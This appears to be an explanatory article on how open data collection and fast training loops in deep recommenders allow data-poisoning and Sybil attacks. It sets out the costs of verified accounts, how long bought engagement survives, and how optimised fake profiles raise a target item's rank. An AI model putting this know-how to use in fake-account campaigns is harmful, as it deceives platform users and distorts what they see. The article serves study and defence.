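# Open data collection and the training loop in deep recommender systems as a route for manipulation

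## How a deep recommender learns from what users do

A recommender system is software that selects videos, products, songs, advertisements or other items to show a particular person, from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Most such systems record what people click, watch, rate and buy, and use that record to estimate what each person will respond to next. A deep recommender makes this estimate with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters through a long series of small corrections based on recorded examples.

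Anyone who can open an account can add to the data a recommender learns from. A seller who wants a product shown more widely, or a rival's product shown less, may therefore be able to use a set of accounts that behave like customers, without breaking into the company's computers. Security researchers call this data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. How far it can succeed depends on what the system does with a click before using it to update the model.

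### The user-item matrix and implicit feedback

An interaction is a recorded user action on an item, such as a click, view, like, rating, purchase, block or report. The platform stores the stream of interactions in an interaction log and makes its training examples from this log. The log is usually pictured as a matrix with one row per user and one column per item. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) defines the entry $y_{ui}$ as 1 if user $u$ has interacted with item $i$, and 0 otherwise.

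Nearly every entry in the matrix is 0. One of their two test sets, from the image-sharing site Pinterest, included only users with at least 20 saved images ("pins"). It had 55,187 users, 9,916 images and about 1.5 million pins, so 99.73% of the matrix was still empty. The recommender predicts a score for each empty cell, then shows each user the few highest-scoring items the user has not yet tried. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) call this list the top K in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*.

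Some feedback is explicit, such as a star rating or a written review. Most is implicit, meaning that preferences are inferred from clicks, views or purchases. Implicit feedback is much easier to gather because platforms can track it automatically, but it is ambiguous. As He and colleagues point out, a 1 means that the user interacted with the item, not necessarily that they liked it. A 0 may only mean that the user never came across the item.

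They turned every rating in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, into a 1, so a film someone hated looked the same as a film someone loved. Other researchers count a rating of 3.5 or more as positive and anything lower as negative. In either case, the training example doesn't record why the user acted, so a click made out of curiosity, an accidental click and a click that somebody paid for are all recorded as a 1.

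Training also needs examples of what users do not want, and implicit data contain few. To supply them, He et al. drew empty cells at random, a method called negative sampling. They used four for each observed interaction in their main experiments and found that three to six worked best. Some of these negatives are wrong, since an empty cell may belong to a film the user would have enjoyed.

### Embeddings and neural matrix factorisation

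An account number carries no information about taste. Recommenders therefore give every user and every item an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts. In matrix factorisation, the older and simpler method, the score of a pair is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them position by position and add up the results. If $p_u$ is the user's embedding and $q_i$ the item's, the score is

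$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \sum_k p_{uk}\, q_{ik}.$$

Users whose lists resemble each other get similar scores, which is how one person's behaviour comes to bear on another's recommendations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that user A has the embedding (0.6, 0.2) and a video has the embedding (0.1, 0.9). Their inner product is 0.24, which the logistic function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, turns into a predicted click probability of 0.560. If A clicks, the observed value is 1, so the error is 0.440. Training with the common log loss then adds to each embedding the other embedding multiplied by this error and a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the video's embedding becomes (0.126, 0.909) and A's becomes (0.604, 0.240), which raises A's predicted probability to 0.573. Predictions for other users change too, because they use the same video embedding. For user B, whose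 embedding is (0.7, 0.1), the predicted probability of clicking the video rises from 0.540 to 0.545, although B has done nothing.

Neural matrix factorisation, or NeuMF, is the design with which He and colleagues replaced the fixed inner product by something learned from data. Each user and each item gets two embeddings, one for each of two parallel parts. The first part multiplies its pair of embeddings position by position, as matrix factorisation does, but keeps the products separate instead of adding them up. The second lays its pair end to end and passes the result through several network layers, each of which takes weighted sums and sets negative values to zero, so that it can represent relations more complicated than a product. A last layer weighs the outputs of both:

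$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \sigma\!\left(h^{T}\begin{bmatrix} p^{G}_u \odot q^{G}_i \\ \mathrm{MLP}(p^{M}_u, q^{M}_i)\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

Here $\odot$ is multiplication position by position, MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the stack of layers, $h$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

To test the design, He and colleagues hid each user's latest interaction, mixed it with 100 items the user had not touched, and checked whether the model ranked it in the top ten. The largest version of NeuMF did so for 73.0% of MovieLens users and 87.7% of Pinterest users. On average, it beat two strong forms of matrix factorisation by a modest 4.5% and 4.9% in relative terms. This test is also far easier than picking the item out of a whole catalogue. Depth improved the second part of the model, which by itself reached 45.3% on MovieLens without hidden layers and 70.7% with four. Huang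 and colleagues later attacked NeuMF in their study of poisoning.

Industrial models use many more features than the identities of the user and the item, but embeddings still take up most of the space. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the production model of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, takes up more than 200 terabytes, nearly all of it embedding tables. Each training step changes only the table rows for users, items or other categories that appear in the current batch of examples. A handful of interactions with an obscure item can therefore account for most of the updates its embedding has ever received.

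### Retrieval and ranking

No platform can run an elaborate network over its whole catalogue each time someone opens the app, so a light model first retrieves candidates and heavier ones then rank them. Retrieval commonly uses a two-tower model. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one in Kuaishou's advertising system. One network turns the user into a vector, another turns each item into a vector, and the score is again an inner product. The platform can compute the item vectors in advance and search them quickly, but the model ignores features that depend on user and item together.

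*Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of hundreds of millions of items on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video service. Before the final ranking, an early ranking model scores about a thousand candidates per request within tens of milliseconds. An item that fails at an early step never reaches the later ones, even if they would have scored it highly.

In mature systems, however, it is standard practice for retrieval, early ranking and final ranking of the same product to share one training set, according to *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026). One recorded interaction can therefore help train all of the models, even though a retrieval model may need only a user's last 100 events and a late ranking model may need a hundred times as many.

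Generative recommenders, a newer family, read a user's history and generate the next item's identifier token by token, much as a language model generates text, instead of scoring a fixed list of candidates. They too learn from interaction histories. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists large short-video platforms among their adopters.

### One click through a production system

Few companies publish much detail about how a click changes recommendations. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, did so in *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), which describes the system behind its recommendation product for business customers. The description below covers that system as it stood in 2022.

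Suppose a user opens an app and a model server returns some videos. The features the model used for this request (who the user is, what the videos are, the context) go into one queue, a buffer that holds messages until another program reads them. The user taps "like" on one video, and that action goes into a second queue. A training example needs both the features and the action, so neither record is enough on its own.

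A program called the joiner pairs user actions with features. Every request carries a unique key, which lets the joiner match an action to the right features even when the two arrive out of order. Actions can also arrive very late, since someone may buy a product days after first seeing it. The joiner therefore keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk, and when an action comes in, it checks memory first and then disk. It then puts the features and a label for what the user did into a third queue as a training example.

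Recommendations that users don't act on outnumber those they do, in some cases by orders of magnitude. To keep these negative examples from overwhelming the positive ones, the system trains on only a sample of them. A model trained this way predicts too many clicks, so the server corrects its output. If training keeps one negative in ten, the odds of a click in the training data are ten times too high, and the server subtracts the logarithm of ten from the model's log odds before converting them to a probability. Because only negatives are sampled, this step doesn't remove any likes or purchases from the data, regardless of who made them or why.

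Training machines read examples from the third queue as they come in, compute the corrections and write them to the training parameter servers, which hold the current version of the model. Users' requests go to a separate group of machines, the serving parameter servers, so the training side has to copy its changes to them while the service keeps running. The models take up several terabytes, which makes them too large to copy in full each time.

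Liu and colleagues exploit the fact that only a small part of the embeddings changes in any short period. The system keeps a list of the users, items and other categories whose embeddings have changed since the last synchronisation and sends only those, at intervals of minutes. In their example, 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each make about 400 megabytes per minute. The network weights that all users and items share drift more slowly, and the system sends them once a day, at an hour with little traffic. So the liked video's own embedding can reach users within minutes, while whatever the like changed in the shared weights waits for the daily copy. (A filter keeps rarely seen identities out of the tables altogether, and the system saves a snapshot of the training servers every day; both matter later as possible protections.)

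A slightly different model then handles the next request and may show the video to other people, whose reactions also enter the queues. In this cycle, called the training loop, recommendations shape what users do, their actions become training data, and the retrained model makes the next recommendations.

### Batch retraining, online training and the speed of the loop

Monolith uses live data for online training, which continuously updates a model from incoming interactions. It can also do batch training, the older method, in which the platform stores interactions and periodically retrains the model on them. The queue of finished examples also feeds a storage system that supplies the data for batch training, for instance when engineers change the model's structure and have to retrain it on historical data.

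Online training is preferred because tastes and catalogues shift quickly. Liu and colleagues measured its benefit with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Using seven days of public advertising data, they trained on the first five and simulated online updates over the last two. Batch models scored about 79.4%, while updating every five hours gave 79.66%, every hour 79.78% and every half hour 79.80%. A live trial on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed far larger gains over batch training, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days, though Liu and colleagues say little about the batch model in that comparison. These results are good evidence for online training. They are weaker evidence for the paper's further conclusion that the interval between updates should be as short as possible, because moving from hourly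 to half-hourly updates in the simulation raised AUC by only 0.02 percentage points.

Companies have still pursued speed. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes a batch phase followed by a streaming phase as the general pattern in industrial recommendation and advertising. *TAGR* (2026) describes a generative model for live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, an app with over 400 million daily users. The model trains continuously on streaming logs and periodically sends its parameters to the serving machines. However, published timings cover different parts of the loop and do not show a trend.

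Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou come closest to timing the full loop. After the system displays an item, waiting for the user to react, processing the log, training and synchronising typically take less than an hour in total, and often about 30 minutes. At Meta, Guo and colleagues describe streaming training that uses examples within seconds, while the same stream goes into storage hourly for batch training. Na and colleagues, also at Meta, time only the last stage, from the training computation to the updated item embedding on the serving machine. This takes about 21 seconds in 99% of cases, compared with around five minutes for the previous system, and the design has run on Instagram Reels since late 2025. Neither Meta figure includes the wait for the user to act.

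The last step, sending updated parameters to the serving machines, is slow because there is so much data to move. In a ByteDance production system that Yu and colleagues examined, more than 10% of the embedding parameters changed within ten minutes, and sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table over an ordinary data-centre link takes over 26 minutes. They propose training small corrections on the serving machines and report updates in under a second, though they tested this on recorded production data and not in a live service.

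Some systems update less often. *GenPage* (2026), on the model that builds Netflix's home page, describes a daily update that starts from the previous day's version and trains on the latest day's data mixed with a sample of older data, plus a larger retraining at longer intervals. A daily update leaves up to a day to detect false interactions before the model learns from them, compared with up to half an hour when updates run every half hour.

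### Where an outsider can act

An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can feed something into a system and so change what it does. Researchers on recommenders tend to use the term without defining it; Zhang and colleagues, for instance, restrict theirs to interaction histories. The attack surface of the pipeline above has two main parts.

The collection stage records interactions and turns them into training data. In Monolith, it consists of the two queues for actions and features, the joiner, and the queue or store of finished examples. Any data that gets through can change parameters that serve every user. Ingestion is the series of steps between a user's action and its use in training. The platform can intervene at each step by rejecting the action on arrival, filtering it out at the joiner, giving it less weight in training, or delaying its use.

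The serving stage applies a trained model to a user's request and returns recommendations. In Monolith, this stage consists of the model servers and the serving parameter servers; in other systems, it also includes the retrieval and ranking steps that run on each request. The ad-ranking model in *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reads a user's most recent events directly at each request, together with a precomputed summary of older ones, so a new click can change the next advertisement that user sees without any retraining. Used this way, the click is an input to a fixed model and affects only that user's account.

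Huang and colleagues divide attacks the same way. Data poisoning uses the behaviour of fake users to compromise a recommender during training, while what they call profile pollution tampers with the recorded behaviour of real users to compromise it at the time of use.

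## What makes interaction data open to outsiders, and what entry costs

Open data collection means collecting training data from anyone who can register and act, without checking that each action expresses a real preference. A free video app is open in three ways. Anyone can add to the interaction log by using the app. Nobody confirms that the person who tapped "like" enjoyed the video. Much of the relevant information is also public, so an outsider can browse the catalogue, read ratings and like counts, and see the app's recommendations, which help an attacker judge whether an attempt is working.

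### Comparison with other kinds of training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a curated dataset of scans that its own radiologists have labelled. Publishing every scan would not by itself let an outsider add to or change the dataset, and a second radiologist can check a doubtful label against the image.

Text scraped from the web is much closer to interaction data, because anyone can publish a page, although the author can't tell whether or when a developer will collect it. Developers can check the pages they collect against other sources, though they may not do so. A page that names the wrong capital of France, for example, contradicts an atlas and thousands of other pages. Developers have no comparable reference for a click, because the main evidence of whether someone wanted to watch a video is that person's own behaviour, and a paid helper can produce the same behaviour.

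If a shop trains its recommender only on verified purchases, each interaction costs the price of a product. The payment record proves the sale but not that the buyer wanted the product. A seller who pays people to buy the seller's own goods gets most of the money back, so the scheme costs the seller only the shop's commission, the delivery and the helpers' pay. The shop's catalogue and reviews remain as public as before.

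A subscription service charges for an account but usually not for its activity. If a subscription costs $10 a month, for example, 1,000 plays in a month cost one cent each. The fee therefore limits the number of accounts much more than the number of interactions, and the service still can't tell whether anybody was listening. Requiring a subscription also keeps more information private, because people who don't subscribe get no personal recommendations to study.

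### Why a recommender cannot close the door

A platform could avoid most of this by training only on data from a fixed group of people whose identities it knows. However, every genuine user starts out unknown to the platform, with no history. He et al. could restrict their Pinterest data to users with at least 20 pins, but a live service has to recommend something to users who have none. It can use newcomers' clicks to adjust their own recommendations without training on those clicks, but the model then learns nothing about what newcomers like.

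New items have no history either. The model can learn how people respond to a video uploaded this morning only from its first viewers, so checking their behaviour before training on it delays that learning. Such a delay may do little harm on average, as the ByteDance simulation suggested, but that average came from advertising data and is weak evidence about a live stream that ends within the hour.

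Most platforms let strangers register with a small detail such as an email address or a phone number, because a paid panel of known people would be a poor substitute. If 10,000 panellists each rated 100 videos a day, they would need 300 days to rate each item once in a pool of 300 million, a plausible size for Instagram Reels. They would also be watching what they were told to watch, while a recommender has to predict what people choose on their own.

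### The Sybil problem

A platform that admits strangers has to work out whether two accounts belong to two people. In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many accounts that appear to belong to different people. Douceur analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another. These networks give the same job to several computers in case one fails or cheats, but this offers no protection if a single cheat is posing as all of them.

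Douceur assumes that a computer on such a network has no physical contact with the others. It receives messages only from identities, meaning names that persist from one message to the next. Information about who is behind an identity can come from a trusted authority, the computer's own tests, or other participants. Douceur then works out how much the computer can still establish without a trusted authority.

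For its own tests, the computer needs a task that one party could not do alone. One of Douceur's examples is a puzzle based on a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of bits in a way that nobody can predict without computing it. The tester sends a random number $y$, and each identity must find numbers $x$ and $z$ such that

$$\text{the last } n \text{ bits of } \mathrm{hash}(x\,|\,y\,|\,z) \text{ are all } 0,$$

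where the bars mean that the three numbers are joined end to end. The only method is trial and error, and each extra bit doubles the work, while checking an answer takes one computation. The tester can't make the puzzle harder than the weakest honest participant can manage. An attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can therefore solve $\rho$ puzzles, rounded down, and pass as that many identities.

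Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle, register, and use the same machine to solve the next, creating any number of false identities.

Asking other participants to vouch for identities doesn't help much. If a computer accepts any identity that $q$ accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who controls $q$ accepted identities can vouch for as many false ones as they like. Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest participant can create false identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker can divide the participants into groups of $q$ and pass each group's test under a different name. With 1,000 honest participants and $q = 10$, this produces 100 false identities, each with enough vouchers to be accepted everywhere.

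Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if participants have nearly equal resources, all of them test all identities at the same time, and an identity needs more vouchers than there are cheats. He considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which sorted 90 papers that mention the problem, also found no general solution.

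Douceur's proof does not carry over directly to recommenders, because it assumes that no authority verifies identities. A platform can act as that authority, for example by asking every user for a passport. Most platforms don't, so the weaknesses he identified reappear. Users register at different times over many years, so an attacker can reuse the resources that got one account through the check to register another, unless the check uses them up.

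Douceur also warned about systems that implicitly rely on identities issued by another organisation. His example was a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. Its security depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses, and a privacy change to the addressing scheme could have undermined that security. A platform that asks for a phone number depends in the same way on mobile carriers, which make money by selling numbers, including several to the same customer.

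### Cheap pseudonyms

A platform can close a false account it catches, but how much this deters anyone depends on the cost of opening another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this cost by modeling a large online community as a repeated game between strangers. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full record attached to each name, and in each round a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

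When names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1 but then loses 2, because the next partner sees the record and retaliates.

Friedman and Resnick then let players change their names for free, and assume that nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer. A player can now cheat, take a new name and meet a partner who suspects nothing. In theory, the community could prevent this with a rule that everyone cheats forever once anyone has cheated, but people make mistakes, and a single slip or one malicious player would then end cooperation for everybody.

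What does work is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a good record. Starting again under a new name then costs about as much as cheating gains. The average payoff per round, which would be 1 under full cooperation, falls to

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

This value is 0.947 if a tenth of the players leave in each round and 0.889 if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better. Real newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, bear most of the loss.

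An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick show that it works badly when some people are much richer than others. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so full cooperation is worth about 10 to each of them, and a rich player feels a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one. To cancel a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, the fee would have to be 100, ten times what a poor player could gain by joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer a system that gives each person a single permanent pseudonym, a form of identity check that need not reveal who the person is.

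In this model, someone drops a name with a bad reputation and takes a new one, while a Sybil attacker holds many names at once. Users of a recommender also don't meet in pairs or retaliate against each other. But the model's argument about punishment still applies. Banning an account sets its owner back only by what it takes to replace it, including the time needed to make the replacement look established. Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame most failures of online accountability on how easily people can discard an identity, rather than on anonymity itself. However, a recommender that distrusts new accounts puts the burden on newcomers, whose tastes it needs to learn.

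### The price of a verified phone number

Platforms most often check identity at registration by texting a code to a phone number. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues describe a market in which sellers receive these codes for buyers. They built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track the market's prices daily across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The platforms include social media, shops, games, and music and video streaming services, many of which run recommenders.

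To build the index, the researchers identified seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and considered the ten largest. The index uses four sellers at any one time according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), and five according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. A program collects each seller's price for one verification and the number in stock for every combination of country and platform. The index averages the prices, weighted by stock. If one seller offers 900 verifications at $0.10 and another offers 100 at $1.00, the weighted average is $0.19, while the plain average would be $0.55.

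Two choices probably bias the index towards lower prices. The researchers gave more weight to sellers with larger stocks, relying on the sellers' own figures. They also used only public price lists, which excluded one large seller that requires a login and charges more.

The *Science* study covers prices from July 2024 to July 2025. Verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification requirements. The Russian price is now largely outdated, because Russia banned third-party registration and sellers had withdrawn Russian numbers by September 2025.

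Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta and Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. The messaging services Telegram and WhatsApp cost far more, at $0.89 and $1.02. A seller can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, earning back its cost on the popular ones and making extra profit on the rest. Douceur's point about reusing computers also applies to phone numbers.

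The researchers also examined prices in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but they found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They suggest this is because messaging accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign number would arouse suspicion, while other users can't easily tell where a Facebook account was registered. If they are right, high prices in one country do little to protect a global recommender. An attacker can register accounts wherever it is cheap, unless the platform gives local accounts more influence over what local users see.

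At the average TikTok price, a thousand verifications would cost about $110. But each verification is only one attempt to pass one check, and it may fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At a 21% success rate, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average. The account then has to survive long enough to be used, and the index doesn't measure how long accounts last.

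### How much bought engagement survives

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a NATO-accredited research organisation that does not speak for NATO, provides some evidence on whether inauthentic engagement survives. Such engagement consists of views, likes, follows or comments that do not express an account holder's own interest. The Centre has bought it repeatedly since 2019 to see how platforms respond. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, report the latest round, run from September to November 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte.

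The researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 of their own accounts and bought followers and engagement from ten providers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and traced the activity to 30,011 fake accounts. Many of these accounts were also promoting cryptocurrency scams, commercial products and political content. A buyer can therefore rent existing accounts, and many customers share the cost of creating them.

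The researchers also compared the prices of ready-made accounts, which averaged about one euro cent for Instagram and X and about 72 cents for VKontakte. The Instagram and X accounts are cheaper than a single verification in the Cambridge index, but the prices come from different sellers and are for different products. Neither study shows how long an account at the average price would last.

After five weeks, the researchers found that platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. This average counts every platform equally, and the individual rates ranged from 4% to 96%. The addition of Bluesky in 2025 does not explain the rise, because the average without it is still 49.7%. The researchers also recorded how much of the engagement was still visible after four weeks.

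| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Engagement remaining after four weeks, 2024 | Engagement remaining after four weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99.32% | 70.35% |
| X | 82% | 61.91% | 43.41% |
| YouTube | 55% | 78.71% | 56.20% |
| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93.48% | 79.40% |
| Instagram | 22% | 98.62% | 84.03% |
| TikTok | 4% | 99.85% | 83.13% or 68.13% |

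For TikTok in 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give 83.13% in their text and 68.13% in their table. Whichever figure is correct, all six platforms they tested in both 2024 and 2025 removed more engagement in the second year.

Removing an account often leaves its activity in place. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but about 70% of their engagement remained. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. If a platform's training data follow the same pattern, a fake account's past interactions stay in the log after the account is closed.

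User reports did little. The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts after five weeks, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X, which had already removed 82% of all the fake accounts without user reports, removed only 2.5% of those in the sample. When the researchers showed TikTok some of the manipulated posts, it removed the false activity from those posts but left similar activity on the others. TikTok could evidently remove false activity once someone pointed it out, which suggests that its routine detection was the weak point.

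Delivery also slowed, with about 96% of the purchased engagement arriving within 72 hours in 2024 and about 76.5% in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign of better detection. It could also mean that providers have started spreading out their activity to make it look more natural. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

A separate test used fake comments bought for paid advertisements. After three days, none of the comments ordered for TikTok had appeared and fewer than 1% had on Facebook, but Instagram showed more than three times the number ordered. TikTok had the strongest result in this test despite having the lowest account removal rate in the main experiment. It may block some fake activity on arrival, which a count of deleted accounts would miss, but the providers may also have failed to deliver the comments.

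The experiment measured the engagement visible to visitors on each post. It did not test whether any recommender trained on that engagement or whether the platforms showed the posts to more people because of it. A platform can display a purchased like but exclude it from training. It can also delete a like after the model has learned from it, since a training loop as fast as Kuaishou's uses new interactions long before the experiment's four-week count of the remaining engagement.

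## How a few false interactions change a trained model

A fake profile is an account whose interactions somebody has made up to influence a recommender's model. It affects the model only if those interactions get into the training data, and this section assumes they do. The target item is the item the attacker wants people to see more or less often. Huang and colleagues study only promotion, since an attacker can push an item down the lists by pushing others up.

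### The attacker's problem

Researchers usually measure an attack's success by the hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose recommendation list contains the target item. If a service has 10,000 genuine users and 25 of them have the target in their top ten recommendations, the hit ratio is 0.25%.

The attacker's means are limited. Huang and colleagues allow at most $m$ fake profiles, each of which interacts with the target and at most $n$ other items, called filler items. The cap on fillers reflects the risk of discovery, because most people rate few items and an account that rated thousands would stand out. If $y_{(v)}$ is the row that fake user $v$ adds to the user-item matrix, the attacker wants to solve

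$$\max_{y_{(v_1)},\dots,\,y_{(v_m)}} \mathrm{HR}_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y_{(v)}\|_0 \le n+1, \qquad y_{vi} \in \{0,1,\dots,r_{\max}\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{HR}_t$ is the hit ratio of target $t$, $\|y_{(v)}\|_0$ is the number of items the fake user has interacted with, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating (5 for star ratings, 1 for clicks).

The formula hides a second problem inside the first. The hit ratio belongs to the model as it stands after training on genuine and fake rows together, so the attacker can't evaluate a set of fake profiles without first solving the platform's own training problem,

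$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}\big(w,\; Y \cup y_{(v)}\big),$$

where $Y$ is the genuine data, $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error. Every candidate needs a newly trained model, and the candidates are endless. With 30 fillers and the 1,682 films of MovieLens-100K, a small version of MovieLens, a single fake profile has more than $10^{64}$ possible sets of fillers. Small improvements are hard to find too. An item is either on a list or off it, and a slight change to one fake profile usually leaves every list as it was.

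Researchers therefore work with approximations. They replace the hit ratio with a quantity that changes smoothly as the target climbs. For each genuine user $u$ with recommendation list $L_u$, Huang and colleagues use

$$\ell_u = \max\Big\{\min_{i \in L_u} \log \hat{y}_{ui} - \log \hat{y}_{ut},\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

which is the gap between the lowest-scoring item on the list and the target. The gap shrinks as the target approaches the list. Once the target is on the list by a margin of $\kappa$, the term stops falling, so the optimisation concentrates on users whom the attack has not yet reached.

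The attacker also cannot see the platform's model, so they train a surrogate model on whatever interaction data are available. They design the fake profiles to mislead the surrogate and rely on transfer, meaning that profiles that mislead one model also mislead another that learns from the same data.

### A worked example with item similarity

An older and simpler kind of recommender, the kind behind "people who bought this also bought", shows why false interactions work at all. It compares items by cosine similarity. For data that consist only of 0s and 1s, this is the number of users two items share, divided by the square root of the product of their user counts:

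$$\mathrm{sim}(A,T) = \frac{|U_A \cap U_T|}{\sqrt{|U_A|\,|U_T|}}.$$

Suppose that a popular item A has 1,000 users, the target T has 10, and one person has used both. Their similarity is $1/\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 10} = 0.01$, and T appears nowhere near the list beside A. Now 50 fake users click on both. A has 1,050 users, T has 60, and they share 51, so the similarity becomes

$$\frac{51}{\sqrt{1{,}050 \times 60}} \approx 0.20.$$

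A competing item with 400 real users, 120 of whom also used A, has a similarity to A of about 0.19. T now ranks above it, even though forty times as many real people chose that item as chose T.

43 fake users would have been enough. If the target had started with 400 users of its own, six of them shared with A, its similarity would also have started at about 0.01. But 50 fake users would have raised it only to 0.08, and the attacker would have needed 133 to pass the rival. Rarely used items can be moved with fewer fake users because those users can supply most of the evidence about them.

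The number of accounts an attacker needs doesn't depend on the size of the platform. As long as A and its rival have the same users, 43 accounts have the same effect on a site with 10,000 members as on one with a billion. The attacker needs more accounts when A is more popular. If A had a million users and the rival 400,000, with 120,000 in common, the attacker would need about 36,000 accounts.

### How shared users pull embeddings together

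Training a neural recommender such as NeuMF has much the same result, although the model doesn't compute this similarity. Each recorded click pulls the user's embedding and the item's embedding towards each other. If a fake user clicked on A and T, its embedding therefore ends up near both items' embeddings and pulls them towards it.

The fake interactions move T's embedding much more than A's. In the example, fake users supply 50 of T's 60 positive examples, or 83%, but less than 5% of A's. A's embedding stays roughly where it was because most of its positive examples come from its thousand genuine users, while T's moves towards it. People who like A have embeddings that score highly with A, so they now get higher scores with T as well, even though they haven't done anything new.

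This also explains why fake users click on filler items. A fake user who clicked only on T would add to T's popularity without connecting it to anybody's taste. Filler clicks make the fake user resemble genuine users with a particular taste, so the model associates T with that taste.

Negative examples have the opposite effect. With the four random negatives per interaction that He and colleagues used, each film in MovieLens-100K would serve as a negative example about 240 times in every pass over the data, regardless of its popularity. A film with five ratings has only five positive examples to offset these, and 47 fake users raise that number to 52. The same 47 users make little difference to a film with 500 ratings.

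### From hand-made profiles to optimised ones

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the early history of these attacks, which researchers first called shilling. Early attacks built fake profiles by simple rules that ignored the details of the recommender. In a random attack, each fake user rates the target and some random filler items. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues introduced the bandwagon attack in 2005. It uses very popular items as some of the fillers, so that each fake user shares rated items with many real users.

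In 2016, Li, Wang and colleagues framed profile design as an optimisation problem for recommenders based on matrix factorisation. Fang, Yang and colleagues did the same in 2018 for recommenders that treat users and items as a network. Huang and colleagues applied Fang's formulation to deep recommenders and used it to attack NeuMF.

The surrogate model first trains on the data as usual. Further training then shifts it towards the result the attacker wants, with the target item ranked high on many users' lists, while keeping its other predictions accurate. The items it then predicts a fake user would like make good fillers, because a user with those tastes is consistent with the target being popular. The method also discourages reusing the same fillers, so the target is linked to more of the catalogue.

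They tested it on MovieLens-100K (943 users), MovieLens-1M (6,040 users and 3,706 films) and music data from Last.fm, which they cut down to 701 users and 1,594 artists. Each fake user had 30 filler items, and each recommendation list had ten places. Because training is partly random, they trained the victim model 30 times in each setting and averaged the results. The table gives hit ratios when the number of fake users is 5% of the number of genuine users.

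| Data and type of target | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | Matrix factorisation attack (Li) | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.25% | 0.78% | 0.81% | 0.90% | 1.51% |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0% | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 2.06% |
| Last.fm, random | 0.24% | 2.16% | 1.76% | 2.10% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.03% | 1.18% | 0.94% | 1.18% | 1.61% |
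| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0% | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.60% |

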